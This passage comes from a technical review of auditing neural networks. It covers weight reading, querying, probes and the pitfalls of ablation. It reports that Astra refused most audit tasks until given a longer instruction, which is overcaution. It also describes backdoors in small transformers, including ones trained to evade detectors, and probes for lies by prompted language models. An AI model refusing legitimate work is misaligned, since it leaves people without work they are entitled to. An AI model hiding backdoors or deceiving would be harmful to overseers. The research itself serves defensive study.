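Liu and Yang tested how much weight access adds when the auditor can also run computations. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained small networks to predict death within a month. The networks had between 105 and 38,401 weights, and most took ten clinical facts, such as age, and ten invented laboratory values as inputs. Because the laboratory values were invented, medical knowledge couldn't help a model guess their effects.

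In most networks they planted one relationship by changing how the simulation generated deaths. One such relationship was a threshold, which added 0.9·max(l₃ − 6, 0) to the log-odds of death, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death and l₃ is a laboratory value. Another was an interaction, which raised the risk of death only when two laboratory values were both high. Some networks had no planted relationship and served as controls.

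Astra's task was to explain the network and write a simpler formula that reproduced its predictions. A script then measured the planted relationship in both the network and the formula. For the threshold, it took the effect of raising l₃ from 5 to 9 and subtracted the effect of raising it from 1 to 5. In the simulation, this gives 0.9·3 − 0 = 2.7. The formula counted as a success if its value had the same sign as the network's and was at least half as large.

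Astra worked under three conditions:

- the weights in the prompt, with no tools
- a calculator that could run Python code, with the weights and a function that returned the network's predictions
- the same calculator with only the prediction function

The table shows how often it recovered the planted relationship. The results without tools are for the default one-sentence instruction.

| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
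|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 (three hidden layers) | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra became unreliable when the network had 3,457 weights. Its formulas for the interaction ranged from no effect to 2.4 times the true effect. Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, so it had computed the gradient at one typical patient and extrapolated linearly from it. The gradient was correct, but the extrapolation described the network poorly far from that patient.

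With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Its estimates were between 0.85 and 1.11 times the true strength. Access to the weights made no measurable difference.

Both calculator conditions had perfect scores, so the comparison can't show whether weights would help on harder problems. The calculator condition with weights also allowed running the network, so the experiment doesn't show what an auditor could learn by computing norms and angles alone.

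### The same network with every weight changed

Liu and Yang also checked whether Astra was recognising a familiar pattern of numbers. Their networks use tanh units, which turn any number into one between −1 and 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z),

v · tanh(w·x + b) = (−v) · tanh(−w·x − b),

so flipping the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weight leaves the function unchanged. Changing the order of the units also has no effect.

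They reordered the units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half the units, which changed every weight but not the function. Without tools, Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strength, 2.44 after the change and 2.35 before it in one network, and 1.71 after and 1.72 before in the other. For networks this small, Astra seems to have worked out what the network computes.

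Norms would pass this test too, because neither change alters the length of a unit's weight vector. The rescaling that makes norms unreliable in ReLU networks doesn't work with tanh units, so the test can't show how Astra would handle it.

### Finding a group the labels had hidden

An auditor usually doesn't know which relationship to look for. In a more realistic test, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. The network's log-odds for this group were 1.60 too low. Astra had to list any groups whose predicted risk didn't fit their other characteristics.

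With the calculator, it found the biased group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On a network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm in six runs, and that run had access to the weights. Without tools, it found the group in two of three runs but placed the age boundary at 70.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Under the default instruction and without tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. With a longer instruction to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. An evaluator who counted the earlier refusals as inability would have underestimated what Astra could do.

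A script with access only to the network's predictions found the biased group in under a second, including when the boundary was at 70. The script had an easier task than Astra, which designed its own search, because Liu and Yang wrote the script's search knowing what kind of group they had planted.

Correcting the network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra did worst at it. Astra was asked to raise the group's log-odds by 1.6, with the calculator and a stated tolerance. It raised them by about 1.5 but also changed other patients' log-odds by an average of 0.2. A script that turned one unit into a detector for the group did slightly better, changing other patients' log-odds by 0.13.

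### When the flaw covers few inputs

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights (433 in the main tests and up to 4,801 in others) and the four rules the networks should follow, but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 that ignored a rule or used a shifted threshold. But it cleared only 2 of 5 healthy networks without being forced to answer.

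Simple static measurements found the same ignored rules and shifted thresholds. To find an ignored rule, Nusrat and Nusrat looked for the rule whose inputs had the smallest average first-layer norm. To find a shifted threshold, they used units that compare the lowest radiation dose achievable for the spinal cord with the limit in the request. With doses divided by 10, such a unit switches on when

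w · (lowest dose − limit)/10 + b > 0,

so the threshold is −10b/w. A unit with w = 2 and b = −0.6, for instance, switches on at a gap of 3 grays, the unit of radiation dose. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, so an auditor facing an unknown flaw might not know to compute them.

They also let Claude test networks with up to 150 requests it designed, instead of showing it the weights. Claude found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold faster this way than by reading the weights.

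Hidden triggers were harder to find. The networks wrongly approved requests that named a missing structure if the volume of the treatment target was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Volumes ranged from 80 to 400, and a fifth of the random test requests named a missing structure, so the flaw affected about 1 in 400 random requests. A set of 150 would have only a 31% chance of including one that hit the trigger. Reading the weights revealed only one of the three triggers.

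### A language model trained to read weights

Astra and Claude had no special training for this work. For *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters specifically to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

They first trained it to predict a transformer's output from the transformer's weights. When it had to compute a whole feed-forward block at once, accuracy stalled at 45%, a level it could reach without using the block's weights. Accuracy rose to 99% on new transformers when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the remaining steps, so like Astra, it needed outside computation.

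They then trained a version to answer questions about harmless oddities in the weights, such as inactive neurons, and tested whether unusual answers revealed backdoors. No backdoored model appeared in training. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for this reader and for a hand-made statistic based on the attention matrices:

| Backdoor | Trained reader | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
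| Trigger at the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Weak trigger at the first position | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The reader was more consistent, while the statistic worked only on backdoors that used the pathway it measured. In a separate test on first-position triggers, the reader scored 0.93. It caught 94% of backdoored models but also flagged 20% of clean ones. If one model in ten had such a backdoor, only about a third of the flagged models would have one.

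The reader probably doesn't work out what each transformer does. When Kabra and colleagues built the reader from the version that had learned to simulate transformers, its overall AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.73. They conclude that the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than the mechanism.

They didn't compare it with querying, and querying might be easy at this scale. The transformers in the simulation experiments had a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. If the backdoored transformers did too, an auditor could try every token in the first position, then every token in the last, in 2,000 runs for each surrounding text.

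### Trading access for data and compute

An auditor who can't access a model's internals may be able to get more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues measured these trade-offs by training small neural networks as probes to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had.

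In the first task, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs and an auditor mainly needs enough of those to estimate it.

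Access mattered more for detecting manipulation, in which a dishonest developer receives a query x but returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer changes but still looks plausible. A probe given only the prediction had an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of how much data or compute it had. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer may help because it retains more information about which input the model received.

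The chance-level result applies to a probe that judges one response at a time on a model it hasn't seen. An auditor with the weights and permission to run them wouldn't need a probe. They could compute the response to x themselves and compare it with the developer's, provided the weights were from the model the developer used.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. These are the average AUCs:

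| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. One layer near the output gave most of the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The value of access also depended on the model. With only the reply text, the AUC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral.

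### More access and new kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on lies that arose in other ways, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models chose a different answer than they gave under neutral conditions, the AUC was about chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

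In that setting, probes did best when given only the reply and a summary of its word probabilities, and adding hidden layers made them slightly worse. More training data also lowered the average AUC on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes that used hidden layers.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned details specific to their training examples. For example, a hidden layer may carry a trace of the instruction to deceive. A probe could use that trace to identify every lie in training but would be useless when a model lies without being told to. Larger probes did slightly better on new lies, by 0.030 on average, so compute didn't have the same drawback.

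An auditor who receives activations therefore also needs examples of the kinds of lie they expect to find.

### From 20 inputs to a language model

Liu and Yang's result that predictions were enough depends on their networks having few inputs and smooth outputs. An auditor can vary 20 numbers one or two at a time and see most of what such a network does. A language model has far too many possible prompts to cover this way. Queries may still be enough for behaviour that is common or that the auditor knows how to provoke, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to reveal a secret trigger.

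Raw weights are probably hard to read in larger models too, because these models require more calculation. Astra became unreliable at 3,457 weights, and Qwen3.5-0.8B has over 200,000 times as many. Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in full weight matrices to become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

Takehi and colleagues tried one audit on a real language model. They gave Astra two copies of Gemma 3 270M, one of which they had trained to agree with its user, and asked it to identify that copy. Astra could analyse the weights with Python but couldn't run either model. According to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, it failed in all four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on up to 16 texts that it chose, it picked the right copy in three out of three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Astra never saw the models' answers,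 whereas an auditor who could query the models could have given both copies a user's mistaken opinion and checked which one agreed.

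## Interventions that gave misleading answers

Researchers usually trust an ablation over a norm or an angle when they disagree. That is reasonable only if the ablation removed what they meant to remove and nothing else in the model hid the effect. Well-known interventions have failed to meet both conditions, and in several cases a measurement of the weights or activations could have revealed the problem.

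### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every head h in a layer computes its own vector zₕ. The layer then combines the vectors through an output matrix W:

o = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂,

where Wₕ is the block of W that reads head h. To ablate head h, a researcher has to set zₕ to zero before this step, which removes Wₕzₕ from the sum. The program instead zeroed a head-sized slice of o, after the mixing. Each number in that slice contains contributions from all 12 heads, so the program removed a little of every head and left most of head h in place.

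Suppose a layer has two heads that each compute one number, z = (2, 1), and an output matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The normal output is Wz = (3, 1). Ablating the first head correctly means zeroing its number before multiplying by W, which gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number of the output instead gives (0, 1).

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model read four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Each method measured a head's effect as the drop in the log-probability of the right word. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common, though two lists drawn at random would also have no overlap about 84% of the time. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no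 head in common.

A static score that tracked the true effects perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.057 with the faulty ablation's results, so an auditor would probably discard it. The error is also hard to notice because the faulty edit still changes the model's output. Huang's corrected code checks before each run that the edit zeroes the requested head's numbers and no others.

### What held-out data and controls restored

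Measuring accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of a set of simple additions. An ablation can't lower a score of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, it can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used log-probability, which can still change in both cases.

With the corrected method, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured them again on 100 others. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets of examples had a rank correlation of 0.974. On the new examples, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets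 of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27. The difference between the two tasks, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not significantly (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result, and the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the chosen heads were clearly more important for copying (p = 0.001).

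Addition is also an awkward comparison, because a model that never gives the right sum has no ability to add that an intervention could damage. Three of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer. An auditor could say that these heads matter for copying in GPT-2, but not that they are specific to copying.

Huang matched the comparison heads by layer but not by the size of their outputs. In Bektursun's robot experiment, most of one head's apparent special role disappeared when it was compared with heads that had similar output-projection norms. An auditor could run the same check on Huang's five heads, using GPT-2's weights to choose the comparison heads.

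### Edits outside the model's normal range

Huang did not repeat the test with average values, so part of the measured effect may be a reaction to unnatural zeros. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use simple geometry to show how easily an edit can leave the model's normal range. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. Unless a convex region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, some patch of this kind will leave it.

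Grant and colleagues then measured three kinds of real edits in language models: adding a difference of average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. For each, they computed the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations, which is roughly how far the points in one set have to move to match the other. All three methods put the edited activations further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. They don't take this as proof that the methods gave wrong answers.

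An edit outside the normal range is harmless if later computation ignores the unusual part. If the next step multiplies by W and the unusual part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. The edit can mislead if it activates something that is normally silent. Their example contains the unit

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5 and causes the network to answer A, although natural A inputs never activate this unit.

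Adding the same difference to the second B state also produces A, but through a unit that does respond to some natural A inputs. A researcher who reported only that the edit worked both times would miss that it worked in different ways. The difference matters for claims about how the model normally recognises A, but much less for controlling its answer.

To test whether an edit is harmless, Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural states nearest to the edited one and isolating the part of the edit that departs from them, which is a static measurement. The researcher then intervenes again, adding this part to many natural states and checking whether the output changes. An edit that passes can still change the output in a context the researcher didn't test.

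In 30 training runs on small synthetic tasks, learned interventions were less accurate on new classes when the departure was larger. The size of the departure explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. Nobody has shown that the relationship is as strong in language models.

### How far zero is from normal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give auditors a way to calculate how extreme an ablation is before running it. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Every statement had a partner of the opposite truth value that was otherwise worded the same. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of

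λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron far past its value on the false one. On the false statement the dose is +5, which exaggerates the original signal. Zero ablation doesn't remove the information about truth in either case, but setting the neuron to 5 would remove it in both.

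Ablating to the dataset average doesn't always solve this, because pairs have different midpoints. If a′ − a is small, even a modest difference between v and m produces a large dose. An auditor can compute every dose from recorded activations and see which prompts the ablation would push outside the range from −1 to 1.

### When other components compensate

An ablation can also have little effect because other parts of the model make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The static measure was how much the layer directly raised the score of the preferred token, which they calculated from the layer's recorded output and the model's output matrix. The interventional measure was how much that score dropped when they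 replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect on the output than the layer's direct contribution. The effect should have been larger, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less.

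The static measure correctly described the layer's direct contribution, while the ablation measured how much the answer changed after the rest of the model had adjusted. An auditor who trusted only the ablation would have wrongly concluded that the static measure exaggerated the layer's role. The single-expert ablations described earlier could have missed contributions in the same way.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured how much later components compensate when a single attention head is ablated, using a million tokens of ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, later components partly compensated for many of the heads in later layers, so ablating one of these heads still had a small effect.

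When some heads are removed, others can compensate for much of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Removing the three heads that mainly copy the name changed the model's preference for it, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads made up most of the difference. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

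To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and looked for heads whose ablation had a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other groups of three heads, matched for depth, damage and the size of the change in the output. The method therefore depends on the auditor choosing the right heads to remove first.

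Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model, even to someone who has its activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components usually aren't inactive at all. In their account, a later component's contribution to the right verdict follows a straight line,

E(λ) = b + γλ,

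where λ is the dose applied to the main neurons. If b = 1 and γ = −2, the component lowers the right verdict's score by 1 in normal use and raises it by 3 when the main signal is reversed. It seems to step in, though its response to the signal never changed. Of 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

The weights partly predicted which components would respond. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between what the main neurons write and what each later component reads, and compared it with the values for random components in the same layer. This measure's rank correlation with the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. An auditor could use it to list possible compensators before ablating anything. But it doesn't predict the sign of the slope, and it correlates about as well with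 a component's ordinary effect, so it isn't specific to compensation. Most of the evidence also comes from one true-or-false task.

### A direction with more effect than its whole layer

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is, while patching along a direction can produce the opposite error. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a network that copies its input x. The network computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

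The state for x = 1 is (1, 0, 1). Patching it from x = 3 along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3, matching x = 3. The direction therefore seems to carry the input, although the network normally uses only the third number. The patch works because the difference in the first number between the two states changes the second number, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. In the eighth feed-forward layer, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching all of the layer's activations, which include that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

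The weights helped explain this. The layer's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the patch's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect should have stayed about the same if the direction carried the information the model uses. In a similar test on a residual-stream direction, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

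Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation and argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that, in the copying network, a change of coordinates would make the supposedly false direction the one that carries the signal. They think this defence is weaker in a real transformer, where the change of coordinates would have to combine activations from different components.

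### Predicting the exaggeration from an angle

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared trained directions with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. In 16,489 of them, a direction trained with the usual DAS objective had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state.

For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of (w·d)(Δ·d), where Δ is the difference between the two states and w is the gradient of the output. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch, w·Δ. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the one perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. Patching only the first direction has a larger effect than the whole patch only because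 it leaves out the negative effect of the second.

If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole patch, is

½ · (1 + 1/cos θ).

The formula gives 1.21 at 45° and about 3.4 at 80°. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the model's final state, just before the output scores. In most of the models they tested, the formula predicted the largest effect they could find to within about 2% to 6%, before they had trained any direction. The calculation needs gradients but no edits to the model.

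Much of the excess comes from training the direction to have as large an effect as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of the whole patch, its effect at the final state was typically within 3% of that target. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence against a static measurement that found little at the same place.

### Editing facts where tracing doesn't find them

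Two interventions can also disagree. Causal tracing tries to find where a model holds a fact. A researcher adds noise to the subject in "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the original activations around one layer and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. ROME, an editing method, changes a layer's output matrix to make the model give a new answer.

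*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) did not find the expected link between the layers where tracing finds a fact and the layers where editing works best. For 652 facts in the language model GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

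Tracing may have predicted editing success poorly in part because scores were near the maximum. The average editing score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict within most layers. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. Tracing did predict success somewhat when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by restoring the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

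Makelov and colleagues argue that an edit to a feed-forward layer can work by activating a normally unused path, whether or not the layer stores the fact. They imitated ROME edits by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the editing score fell below 0.001.

Tracing measures where restoring information is enough to recover an answer, while editing measures where a change can override an answer. So if an auditor's static measurement points to layer 15, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the measurement was wrong.

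### Checks before rejecting a geometric finding

Before an auditor rejects a geometric finding because an intervention contradicts it, they should check the intervention itself. They can do some of this with weights and recorded activations:

- Compare the edited activations with natural ones on the same kind of prompt, and calculate the dose where matched pairs are available.
- Choose comparison components from the same layer with similar output norms.
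- For a patched direction, use the next weight matrix to find the part that can't affect the output.
- List later components that read strongly from the ablated one, since they may compensate for it.

The remaining checks require running the model:

- Confirm that the edit changes only the intended numbers, and that removing it restores the original output.
- Ablate a component already known to matter, to show that the test can detect an effect.
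- Measure an outcome that can still rise or fall, such as log-probability, and report the uncertainty.
- Select components on one set of prompts and test them on another, against random and matched controls.
- If the edit falls outside the normal range, repeat it with activations from a suitable natural input.
- If a single ablation has no effect, remove the likely backups as well.
- Compare any trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place.
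- Test the claim the geometry was meant to support. An effect on one task can't establish that a component is specific to it, and a successful edit can't establish where the model stores a fact.
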